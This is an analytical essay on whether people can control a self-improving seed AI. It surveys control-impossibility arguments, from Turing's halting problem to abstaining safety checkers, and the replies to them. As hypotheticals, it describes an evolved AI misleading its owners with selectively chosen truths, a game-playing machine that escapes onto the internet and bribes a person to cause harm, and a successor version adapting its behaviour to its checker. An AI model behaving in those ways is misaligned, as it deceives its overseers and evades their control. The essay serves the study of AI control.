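# Can people control a self-improving AI through its first version if they understand neither superintelligence nor themselves?

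## What is the argument, and who has made it?

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people build and that can then improve its own design. Each improved version may be better than the last at designing its successor, so the process could repeat many times. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it went on long enough it might produce a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of intellectual work. The evolved AI, meaning whatever the seed has become after many rounds of rewriting, might contain little or nothing that a person wrote. (The word implies no biological evolution.)

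People do choose the seed, though, and the question is whether its makers can choose well enough to control what it becomes. Epistemic pessimism is the view that this kind of control is impossible or very unlikely because people understand neither superintelligence nor themselves.

The makers would want to determine the system's traits, which are lasting dispositions such as honesty, a goal, or willingness to accept correction. In direct shaping, they choose a trait and put it into the system themselves. In indirect shaping, they set up a process, often using other AI systems, that is meant to find the right traits or maintain them.

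Suppose a company builds a seed that writes software and answers questions, and the designers want it to be honest. Using direct shaping, they define honesty as never asserting anything that the system's own records mark as false, build in that rule, and test the system until they are satisfied. The system then starts rewriting itself. The first few versions are faster but otherwise familiar. Around the tenth version, the system replaces its records with a more efficient way of storing information that doesn't mark anything as true or false. The honesty rule is copied word for word, but it no longer refers to anything. By the hundredth version, the AI might be scrupulously honest, or it might never say anything false but choose true statements that mislead its owners. To find out which, the designers would have to examine code they didn't write, using a definition of honesty they can now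 see was too narrow.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The pessimist's argument has four premises:

1. The superintelligence premise: people cannot understand what a superintelligence is or how it would think.
2. The self-knowledge premise: people cannot fully understand their own minds.
3. The control premise: to give a system a trait directly, one must understand both the system and the trait.
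4. The rewriting premise: a trait lasts only if the rewrites preserve it, and designers cannot follow the rewrites.

The conclusion is that people cannot fix the traits of the evolved AI by directly shaping the seed.

The argument depends most on the control premise, which links not understanding something to being unable to control it. Without it, the superintelligence and self-knowledge premises would show only that there are two things people do not understand, not what people can or cannot do. The rewriting premise answers the obvious objection that designers need only understand the seed, which might be no more mysterious than other software. The conclusion covers only direct shaping. A pessimist who also wants to rule out indirect shaping needs something more, and one use of the self-knowledge premise is to try to supply it.

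That premise can support the argument in two ways. One concerns values. Honesty is a human idea, and people apply it by standards that they cannot wholly inspect. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, observed that introspection reaches only the highest levels of the mind: a person can remember a birthday party but cannot remember the hippocampus encoding the memory. If people recognise a deception when they meet one and cannot say what they went by, they cannot write the standard down for a machine. (A limit on introspection is a weaker thing than a limit on science, which can study the hippocampus from outside. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for the stronger limit.)

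The argument can also start from the claim that no mind can fully understand itself. If that is true, the AI cannot fully understand itself either, and so cannot vouch for its own rewrites. This would undercut the plan to leave the checking to the AI. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) gives several reasons to take this limit on self-understanding seriously. A squirrel lacks the capacity to understand a squirrel's brain. A system that can analyse itself completely at first may lose that ability as it grows more complex. And a system that modelled itself in full would use all its memory on the model and have none left to record the result.

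But Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offered these as obstacles to recursive self-improvement itself. If a system that cannot understand itself also cannot improve itself, no evolved AI ever appears and there is nothing to lose control of. The pessimist's argument therefore requires a machine that can make itself more capable without understanding itself. Such a machine is conceivable, because it might improve by trial and error. It is fairly easy to test whether a new version solves more problems, but much harder to test whether it is still honest.

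### Where the parts come from

No one author supplies the whole argument. The oldest part is the idea of a machine that starts small and grows. Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that programmers should imitate a child's mind and then educate it. This child machine grows by learning and does not redesign itself. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that a year later Turing wrote that a thinking machine would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

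The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) added the idea that people could educate a machine, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its classic form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

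Good accepted some of the superintelligence premise. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thereby also accepted half of the rewriting premise, since a person who cannot guess the principles can hardly follow the redesigns. He did not accept the self-knowledge premise. He thought that designers needed to know more about the human brain or human thought, but he treated this ignorance as a gap that research could fill, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons work together as a step towards filling it. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, on the single condition that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yampolskiy quotes the passage but stops just before this condition, which is an early sketch of indirect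 shaping.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's proviso and thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequences. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described a point at which existing models of the world must be discarded. Vinge said science-fiction writers, who used to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, had reached this point first, because they now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. This is a strong form of the superintelligence premise, though Vinge did not fully keep to it, since he also guessed that superhuman minds would merge and copy parts of themselves and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows.

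Vinge's pessimism about control has a different source. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous machines. Someone could accept this and still think that designers know how to install the rules. Vinge called the coming change a runaway "beyond any hope of control", but he also wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, as a small push sets off an avalanche, and that the right push may not be clear. He did not assert that people don't understand themselves. His closest remark was that amplifying human intelligence ought to be easier than first working out what people really are and then building machines that are all of that.

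Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", according to the entry *Seed AI* on the discussion site LessWrong. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default scenario a single seed AI that is designed to improve itself and becomes superintelligent. He called an AI "Friendly" if it benefits people and does not harm them. He argued that a cautious designer should assume that the system will change its own architecture rapidly and without human input, and that its Friendliness must survive drastic changes in intelligence, outlook and design. The designer should also assume that the system could hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried, and that its programmers will have made fundamental philosophical errors.

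Yudkowsky meant the items on that list as problems to design for, as a bridge-builder plans for ten times the expected traffic, though a pessimist could take the rewriting premise almost unchanged from it. He advised readers not to give up hope too soon, but granted that if the initial system were stupid enough, perhaps no programming or training could create structures that lasted. To deal with programmer error, he divided the task into three problems. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is building a system that can learn what friendliness is, and structure is building one that wants to learn it. Supplying content is direct shaping, while acquisition and structure belong to indirect shaping. He thought that with acquisition and structure in place, even someone who answered the AI's moral questions on gut instinct might succeed. In effect, he denied that the control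 premise settles the matter.

Cortese (2014) argued in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that trying to make a superintelligence less unpredictable, as earlier proposals had, defeats the purpose, because "to remove unpredictability from superintelligence is to remove superintelligence itself." People want a seed AI to think thoughts unavailable to them, so they cannot also demand a complete and accurate forecast of those thoughts.

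The claim is right about the content of new ideas but does not extend to traits such as honesty. A university may hire a mathematician for proofs that nobody on the committee could have foreseen and still be confident that she will not fake them. Cortese would need a further reason to think that if people cannot predict a thinker's ideas, they cannot predict its honesty either. He accepts the premise that people do not understand superintelligence, sides with critics who doubt that goals stay stable through repeated rewriting, and makes no claim about human self-knowledge. He also objects on moral grounds to fixing the values of any self-modifying agent, but this has no bearing on whether designers could do it. He proposes raising human intelligence in step with the machine's.

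Yampolskiy comes closest to holding all four premises. He gives separate arguments that people could neither predict nor comprehend a superintelligence. In 2015 he noted that human programmers have access to their own source code, their DNA, but still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He also pointed out that a safety proof covers only the code it was written for, so an AI that modifies its own code needs a new proof after each change, and that small undetected errors may accumulate over generations. He acknowledged that re-proving slightly modified code may be easier than starting from scratch.

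The nearest text to the control premise is a condition from the writer Worley, which Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Worley's condition is that an AI must learn a person's values, and the person must know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them. This is weaker than what the pessimist needs, because people must know something about the AI but need not be able to state their values, which the AI learns.

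### Three strengths of the conclusion

The same 2020 paper describes its result in two ways. Its abstract has it that advanced AI cannot be *fully* controlled, and its introduction that the control problem is not solvable. These are different claims, and between them lies another. The pessimist's conclusion can mean any of the following:

- No guarantee is possible: no method can make it certain that the evolved AI keeps the trait.
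- Control is unlikely: designers will probably fail with the methods they are likely to have.
- Control is impossible: no method would work, including methods that nobody has thought of.

If control is impossible then it is unlikely, and if it is unlikely then nobody can guarantee it, but none of this runs backwards. Imagine that each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving honesty, independently of the others. After a hundred rewrites the chance that honesty has survived every one is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. Raise the figure for each rewrite to 99.99% and the chance after a hundred is about 99%. There is no guarantee in either case, and only in the first is success unlikely. (Real rewrites need not be independent of each other, and nobody has measured the figure for a seed AI.)

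Yampolskiy moves from the weak claim to the strong one by appealing to the stakes. He says that when human survival is at risk, partial safety does not count as safety, so anything short of a guarantee is a failure. This may be right as a judgement about acceptable risk, and it is a reason not to build the system, but it is not evidence that the system would escape control once built.

Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's objection to hastily calling friendly AI impossible. Such a claim covers every possible design of a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also noticed that people say "impossible" both when they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms and when they just can't see any way to do something. Yampolskiy says he is aiming for a proof. The four premises seem better suited to a weaker conclusion, because they concern what people can know, and a proof of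 impossibility would also have to rule out methods that work without much knowledge.

### Five things "understand" can mean

Three of the four premises depend on the word "understand", or something close to it, and the word has at least five meanings. A patient and the surgeon who is about to repair his knee can illustrate the differences.

1. Predicting actions: knowing what a system will do next. The patient cannot say where the surgeon will cut.
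2. Predicting outcomes: knowing how things will turn out. He is fairly sure that the knee will bend again.
3. Knowing the goals: knowing what the system is trying to bring about. He knows that she wants to mend the knee and is not just running up a bill.
4. Grasping the mechanism: knowing how the system's inner workings produce its behaviour. He has no idea how her brain turns a scan into a plan.
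5. Following an explanation: being able to take in an account that somebody else gives. When she points at the scan and tells him what is torn, he sees why she has to operate.

The patient does well on three of these and badly on two, so the question "Does he understand the surgeon?" is unclear unless we say which sense we mean. Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, similarly divided the understanding of an algorithm into five levels, each defined by what it enables someone to do. For Euclid's method of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the lowest level is getting the answer in easy cases. The higher levels are showing the steps, writing the program, explaining to a novice why the method works, and working out what would change if somebody altered it. They note that a hard-coded script could pass the first three levels. Their levels are depths of one kind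 of understanding, applied to a short procedure, whereas the five senses above are different kinds, and a person can have almost any of them without the others.

The argument holds only if "understand" means the same thing in every premise. The superintelligence premise is most plausible when "understand" means "predict actions", and Cortese's claim supports it in that sense. But the control premise is not plausible in that sense. Designers who want an honest AI need to understand its outcomes and goals well enough to know that what it says will be true and not chosen to mislead. They don't need to know which sentences its hundredth version will say. A pessimist therefore has to show either that people don't understand a superintelligence's outcomes and goals, or that nobody can know its goals without understanding its mechanism.

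## Can the behaviour of a more intelligent system be predicted or checked?

People cannot predict each move of a chess player much stronger than they are. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about advanced AI, argues this using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves themselves, and would then play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers could not play that well, so by building a program that was better at chess than they were, they lost the ability to predict each of its moves.

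Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a proof about superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person. He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions the system will take, even if they know its final goals, but that predictions better than chance remain possible. He treats unpredictability as separate from the claims that a superintelligence could not explain itself and that people could not understand the explanation.

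Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list this result as proven, with the reservation that the proof relies on a definition of superhuman intelligence that Yampolskiy had not stated. They add that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions that are still good enough. The proof also ignores how long a prediction takes. Given enough centuries, someone with Deep Blue's code could work out every move with pencil and paper without being good at chess. But nobody has that long, and people who play worse than Deep Blue have no faster way to work out its moves, so the conclusion holds in practice.

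### Moves and results

The weaker player may still know how the game will end. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, turns a difference in rating into an expected score. If the stronger player is *d* points ahead, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. At a gap of 800 points the exponent is −2, so E is 1/1.01, or about 99%. Now suppose that she has twenty legal moves and her opponent has no idea which she will choose. He gives each a 5% chance. He would be unwise to bet on any particular move, and much more unwise to bet on himself. If the gap widens to 1,200 points, her expected score rises to 99.9%, while her moves are no easier to guess.

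Vingean uncertainty means that as an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of the agent's actions and more sure of their outcome. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, although Arbital uses it to reject the view that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own.

The observer's confidence about the result does not come from his beliefs about the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. At each turn, the observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. He therefore has the same expectations about either opponent's next move. Yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue, because RandomBlue's moves are drawn from his own guesses.

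If Deep Blue plays a move the observer had almost ruled out, he should think his position is worse than he had supposed, because Deep Blue rated that move above every alternative, including the one he thought best. If RandomBlue plays the same move, he should be pleased, because a move picked at random from those he thought unlikely is probably a blunder. An ideal reasoner, who could work out every continuation from every position, would have no gap between beliefs about moves and beliefs about results. People cannot do that calculation, so they use what they know about how the player chooses to judge the likely result.

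### Knowing the goal

The observer knows that Deep Blue plays to win. If another program were equally skilful but played to lose, he could predict its moves no better than Deep Blue's, but he should expect the opposite result. Greater skill makes the result more predictable only to someone who already knows the player's goal.

Deep Blue's programmers knew, because they had chosen the criterion by which it selected moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, doubt that anybody will be in that position with an advanced AI. They consider three accounts of what a system's utility function is, meaning the measure of how much it wants each outcome:

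- It may be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because rabbits eat them. In that case, they argue, it is circular to predict behaviour from goals.
- It may be something that the system learned in training. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth may seem to value solving labyrinths. Given some red paint, it might start painting the floor, because what it learned was to like red ground.
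- It may be something that engineers wrote in by hand. They grant that this would solve the problem, but they call it a technological fantasy for systems of the relevant kind, because the most promising systems acquire their behaviour through training.

The charge of circularity goes too far, because predicting from past behaviour is ordinary induction. If a rabbit has eaten every carrot offered to it for a year, it is reasonable to expect it to eat one tomorrow. But induction is only as reliable as the likeness between the past cases and the next one. The rabbit will be much the same animal tomorrow, while the hundredth version of a self-improving AI may share little with the versions that people watched. The labyrinth robot is therefore the more worrying example. Its makers did not think to test it with paint, so it passed every test they had thought of.

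Yampolskiy quotes a more hopeful reply to Vinge by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that since people will create the first superintelligences, they should be able to influence what those systems value. A superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values, so knowing what its creators will value might be enough to predict the distant future. This argument assumes that creators can reliably pass on their values, so it cannot settle the dispute over whether they can.

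Some predictions about an intelligent agent require no knowledge of its goals. Arbital gives the example of a vast alien machine. Someone who found metal pipes and superconducting cables in it could infer that the builders wanted strong pipes and an efficient way to move electricity, without knowing what the electricity was for. Almost any goal is easier to reach with energy and materials, so an intelligent agent's means may be easier to predict than its ends. Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light is of this type. Such forecasts are of little use to a designer who wants an honest AI, because honest and dishonest systems would both seek energy and materials.

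### Solutions that nobody would recognise

In chess, the weaker player also knows all the rules. His opponent may find a move he overlooked, but it will be a legal move, and he can see what it is once she has played it.

Within a simple enough game, even a more intelligent player cannot surprise people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. People can hold every option in that game in their heads. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its options in their heads. It need not be more intelligent than they are overall, because it may just search a part of the possibilities that people handle badly. Even a computer playing noughts and crosses could in principle act outside the game. In Arbital's example, it switches its own circuits so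 that they work as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

An agent is strongly uncontainable when it can win with options that we could not invent and would not recognise as solutions even if we saw them in advance. Suppose somebody in the eleventh century wants to cool a house. Running water from a nearby river over the walls would make sense to him. But he could not invent an air conditioner, and he would not recognise a drawing of one as a solution, because he lacks the facts about gases and pressure that explain why it cools anything. The example assumes that nobody explains the drawing to him or switches the machine on.

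How often this would happen depends on the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions, and suggests that the richer a domain is, the more likely it is to contain rules that people do not know. Its usual example is human psychology, where people have found many ways of influencing one another, and later discoveries often surprised those who thought they knew the field. If people do not know a domain's rules, they also cannot set a low upper limit on how well the agent might do.

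One argument against strong uncontainability is that people know some domains well enough to rule out certain outcomes. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, where even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. He also quotes the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. A process can also be predictable in outline but not in detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, studied systems whose exact behaviour nobody can find without running them step by step, and found that simpler models could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some. The historical record is evidence on the other side, since people in the tenth century could not have worked out the limits of what people in the twentieth would build, although both had the same kind of brain.

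These replies set outer limits on what a superintelligence could do, but a person who asks it for something also needs to know how it will do it. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. In chess only the result matters, because the moves harm nobody, but someone might be 99% sure that a system will cure a disease and still have no idea what else it will do on the way. To rely on the outcome, people would need to know that the system cares about everything they care about, or that it will refuse certain means whatever the goal. Honesty is a trait of the second kind, and because it applies to every statement the system makes along the way, people can't infer it from a prediction of the final result.

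### A general test for harm

If people cannot predict a system's actions by reasoning about it, they might still be able to check its program with a mechanical procedure before running it. Computability theory, the mathematics of what computers can and cannot work out, is relevant to whether such a check is possible.

In the best-known negative result of computability theory, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. If there were such a checker, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the answer. This program would loop for ever if the answer was "halts" and stop at once if the answer was "runs for ever", so the checker would be wrong in both cases.

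Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to argue that nobody could build a complete safety test for superintelligence. They begin by conceding a good deal. They assume that people can define harm precisely in a programming language. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always says correctly whether running the program on that input will harm people.
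2. Take any program T and input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot hurt anybody. When T has finished, HaltHarm carries out an action that harms people.
4. HaltHarm gets to the harmful action only if T finishes. So it harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it does not.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
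6. T and I could have been anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can solve it, so Harm cannot exist.

This establishes that no procedure can judge every program. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and must have at least one harmful action available to it. Judging such a machine would then mean judging arbitrary programs, so they conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

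Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises the point about halting to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which a computer can easily check. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, since being superintelligent would be a property of behaviour.

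In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Fox (2024) disputes the use of Rice's theorem here. The theorem covers a trait only if programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either all have it or all lack it. Intelligence seems to fail this condition. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would think it less intelligent, even if its answers were the same. Fox argues that containment fails the condition too. A machine could write a secret in its working memory, erase it, and then give the same harmless output as a machine that never stored it. Anyone watching the first machine's memory could read the secret, so only the second machine is contained.

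Honesty would also fail the condition, at least if an honest system is defined as one that never asserts what its own records mark as false. Two systems could make all the same statements even though only one has records that contradict them, so Rice's theorem does not apply directly to honesty. But this helps the designers very little, because the HaltHarm proof relies directly on the halting problem, not on Rice's theorem. A similar proof works for honesty, using a program that runs T on I and then tells a lie. No procedure can determine for every such program whether it will ever lie. Fox accepts that harm is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. He holds only that containment, on his own definition, remains an open question, and he suspects that the answer is also negative.

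### Proofs about particular systems

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which Jaime Sevilla and John Burden wrote for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that nobody needs to judge every program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers routinely work out what particular programs will do, and some write code in a form that makes this easier. Researchers have proved that an operating system does what its specification requires.

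Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people make reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether a given program will behave like one. Someone could always write a program that adds and subtracts correctly but starts giving wrong answers if a certain obscure computation halts. Manufacturers avoid this problem by leaving such computations out.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that restricted programs can be checked, but thought it fails for superintelligence. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, has worked for restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. A superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and a general-purpose programming language, and its input would be the state of the world. They think any restriction that made verification possible would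 leave such a machine useless. CSER answers that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so a machine could solve them without running arbitrary programs. People can in principle follow any program with pencil and paper, yet nobody concludes from this that human beings are unpredictable in principle.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a position between these two. They agree that the theorem does not apply to particular systems, but they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. Large language models (systems that learn from text to produce more of it) can already run any program if they have an external memory to write in, and highly intelligent systems in general probably could too. They conclude that, strictly speaking, people can prove safety only for systems without this ability, and that nobody knows how to build a highly intelligent system that lacks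 it.

That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics requires. A web browser runs whatever program a page contains, and its engineers can still aim to prove that no page can delete a file, by giving the pages' programs no instruction that deletes files. The trouble arises only when the harmful action can depend on the result of the arbitrary computation, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say as much elsewhere in their essay. (They also note that programs which behave as intended in all circumstances are very rare in practice, as anyone who works in computer security can confirm.)

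The browser's method suits some traits much better than others. Engineers can withhold the instruction for deleting files but not one for lying, because lies and true statements are made of the same words. The designers of a calculator also have something definite to prove, because everybody agrees on what the right answer to a sum is. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed a precise definition of harm for the sake of argument, but a designer with no precise definition of honesty cannot state the theorem she would like to prove. Even if people design a seed to be checkable, it may produce a successor that is not, unless each version preserves checkability.

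Alfonseca and colleagues do not claim that the problem is hopeless. They say the best case for superintelligence would be a test with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They compare the problem to identifying "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can do this. The question may still be answerable for programs of a particular size, but the methods needed grow more complex without limit as the programs get larger. They also point out that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events ending in the launch of nuclear missiles, yet people open apps every day with good reason to feel safe.

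In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses their proof and Löb's theorem, which concerns what a system can prove about its own soundness, to argue that complete control is impossible. Haider defines complete control as being able to fully predict the AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Deep Blue's programmers could not fully predict its moves, yet nobody thinks they had lost control of it. If control requires full prediction, then control of Deep Blue was already impossible, for reasons that have little to do with danger. Despite the paper's title, Haider's practical advice is to accept a small error rate and put resources into detecting and limiting harm.

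### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have another argument, which would rule out proofs about particular systems too. It starts from deliberation, the process of weighing reasons and making up one's mind. They hold that nobody can know for certain how a deliberation will end without going through it, since a reason that one has not yet considered may change the outcome. The argument goes:

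1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were an algorithm that could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent system will behave safely, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that bear on its safety.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

The argument for the second premise rests on three claims. An algorithm that predicts whether the system is safe must predict how it will decide on matters that affect safety. The algorithm must also be simpler than the system. And a sufficiently intelligent system can use any computation that is much simpler than itself. So the system could run the algorithm on itself and learn its own decision before deliberating.

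They do not deny that deliberation obeys physical laws. Someone with a perfect brain scanner might be able to predict whether a person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But they deny that the person choosing could use the scan as a shortcut, since working through all that data would take far more computation than just thinking about dinner. They also argue that the first premise is not specific to humans, because any being moved by reasons must weigh those reasons to find out where they lead.

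The claim that the algorithm must be simpler than the system looks vulnerable, because in the brain-scanner example the prediction takes more work than the thing it predicts. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a predictor might be complex without being intelligent, but say nobody has shown how to build one. They worry that a predictor complex enough for the job might itself be a general intelligence, and would then need a predictor of its own. They also consider designing the AI so that it cannot run the algorithm on itself or read its own code. That would block the argument, but they regard it as an ad hoc fix, since nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that can't learn one particular thing.

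A deeper difficulty is that "the results of its deliberation" can mean either the choice the system will make or some general fact about that choice. Before Deep Blue began to search, its programmers could not say which move it would select, but they could be certain that the move would be legal, because Deep Blue considered only legal moves. Deep Blue could itself have contained a statement that its next move would be legal, and the statement would have been true every time. The first premise is plausible if "results" means the choice itself, but a safety proof would need only the general fact, for instance that the system will not assert what it believes to be false, whatever it decides.

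The defenders reply by restricting the argument to deliberations that can change how likely the system is to act unsafely. It therefore applies to a system that could lie and is weighing whether to, but not to one that never considers unsafe actions, because none of that system's deliberations could have this effect. If the premises hold, the argument supports the conclusion that people cannot be certain a system will behave well when its good behaviour depends on making the right decision each time. It does not address whether anyone can build a system that never considers unsafe actions.

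The argument applies only to predictions made with certainty, not to those that come with a probability. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that people often predict their own decisions with high probability. Somebody can be fairly sure, without thinking about it, that he will not have ice cream for dinner. The first premise would therefore be false if it said that no system can predict its own deliberation even with high probability.

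They have two reservations about such predictions. The first is that, when the stakes are this high, a probability is worth having only if someone can prove that its error lies within a stated margin, and they know of no method that would do this for these systems. The 99% in the Elo chess example came from a large number of games between rated players under fixed rules, not from a proof, and it holds for future games because they resemble past ones. To say with similar confidence that an evolved AI will be honest, people would need a long record of similar systems in similar situations, with some way of finding out afterwards whether each had told the truth. Nobody has such a record. People could in principle collect one, although the early cases might do serious harm.

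Their other reservation comes from the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). On their reading, anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for a superintelligence would then be about as complex as the superintelligence and need control just as much. Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem as applying only to optimal regulators, the simplest of which must behave as an image of the system, and that image can leave out much of the detail. A regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without a model of the air currents. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a controller must match what it controls, and Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that probabilistic guarantees are attainable even though absolute ones are not. They don't specify how high the probability would have to be.

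### Checkers that may decline to answer

The HaltHarm proof applies to a procedure that must classify every program as safe or harmful, but a real checker can leave some undecided. It could approve the programs it can prove safe, reject those it can prove harmful, and return "don't know" for the rest. If people run only the programs it approves, they will run no harmful ones, but they will also give up some safe ones. Neither Turing's result nor Rice's theorem rules out such a checker.

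Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), found a limit. They consider AI systems that may abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It answers correctly or abstains.
- A group of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may have a proof, or good test results, or neither.
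- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The proof is closely related to Turing's. In its simplest version, the AI is a checker, A, that reports whether a program always terminates, or abstains. A always finishes, and always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a program G runs A on G itself, loops for ever if A reports that G terminates, and stops otherwise. If A reported that G terminates, G would loop, and if A reported that it doesn't, G would stop. Either report would be false, so an accurate A must abstain, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G terminates, which A cannot do.

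People can be put in the same position as A. Suppose that Anna never says anything false, and somebody asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" Saying no would be false because she would then have answered no, and saying yes would be false because she wouldn't have. She has to keep quiet, so everybody who trusts her can see that the true answer is no. Her silence doesn't show that she is less intelligent than her friends. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior to AI. Their standard for "human-level reasoning" is demanding, since a system falls short if it fails on a single problem that a person can solve, even one that refers to the system itself.

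One extension of the result concerns whether a program finishes within a time limit, rather than whether it ever finishes. For any time limit, there is a program that does not finish within it, and people who trust the checker can prove this in a few lines. An accurate checker will abstain on this program unless the checker runs for nearly the full limit or longer. Another extension replaces termination with harm. If an accurate and trusted checker always finishes and does not enter harmful states itself, there is some program that it cannot clear but that people can prove never enters a harmful state. Training a better checker to handle that program does not solve the problem, since somebody can write a new program about the better checker.

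A version of this result also holds for probabilities, which the self-prediction argument did not cover. Here the checker may claim that a program will halt with some probability, and it counts as calibrated if the true probability is within 0.25 of its claim. Even with this wide margin, for any calibrated checker that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99 and on which the checker always abstains.

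All of these are worst-case results. The proofs use programs built to defeat a particular checker, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could fail on them and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They tentatively suggest that programs which call on the checker may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general enough to consult one another. For example, a company might use a trusted AI to approve each new version of a self-improving system, and the new version might be able to query the same AI and adjust its behaviour to the reply.

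Under the theorem, if the company treats "don't know" as a refusal, it would lose some progress by rejecting a few safe versions, but an accurate checker would still never approve a harmful one. The danger is that the checker may not be accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan define trust as an assumption that a system is accurate, and they point out that people can trust an inaccurate system because their evidence was incomplete or their theory was wrong. A company that had made this mistake would be just as confident when it approved a harmful version.

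## Could people understand a superintelligence if it explained itself?

Someone who cannot predict a system's decisions, and has no general way to check them, might still ask the system for its reasons. Following an explanation should be easier than working the reasons out, just as a student can follow in an afternoon a proof that took ten years to find.

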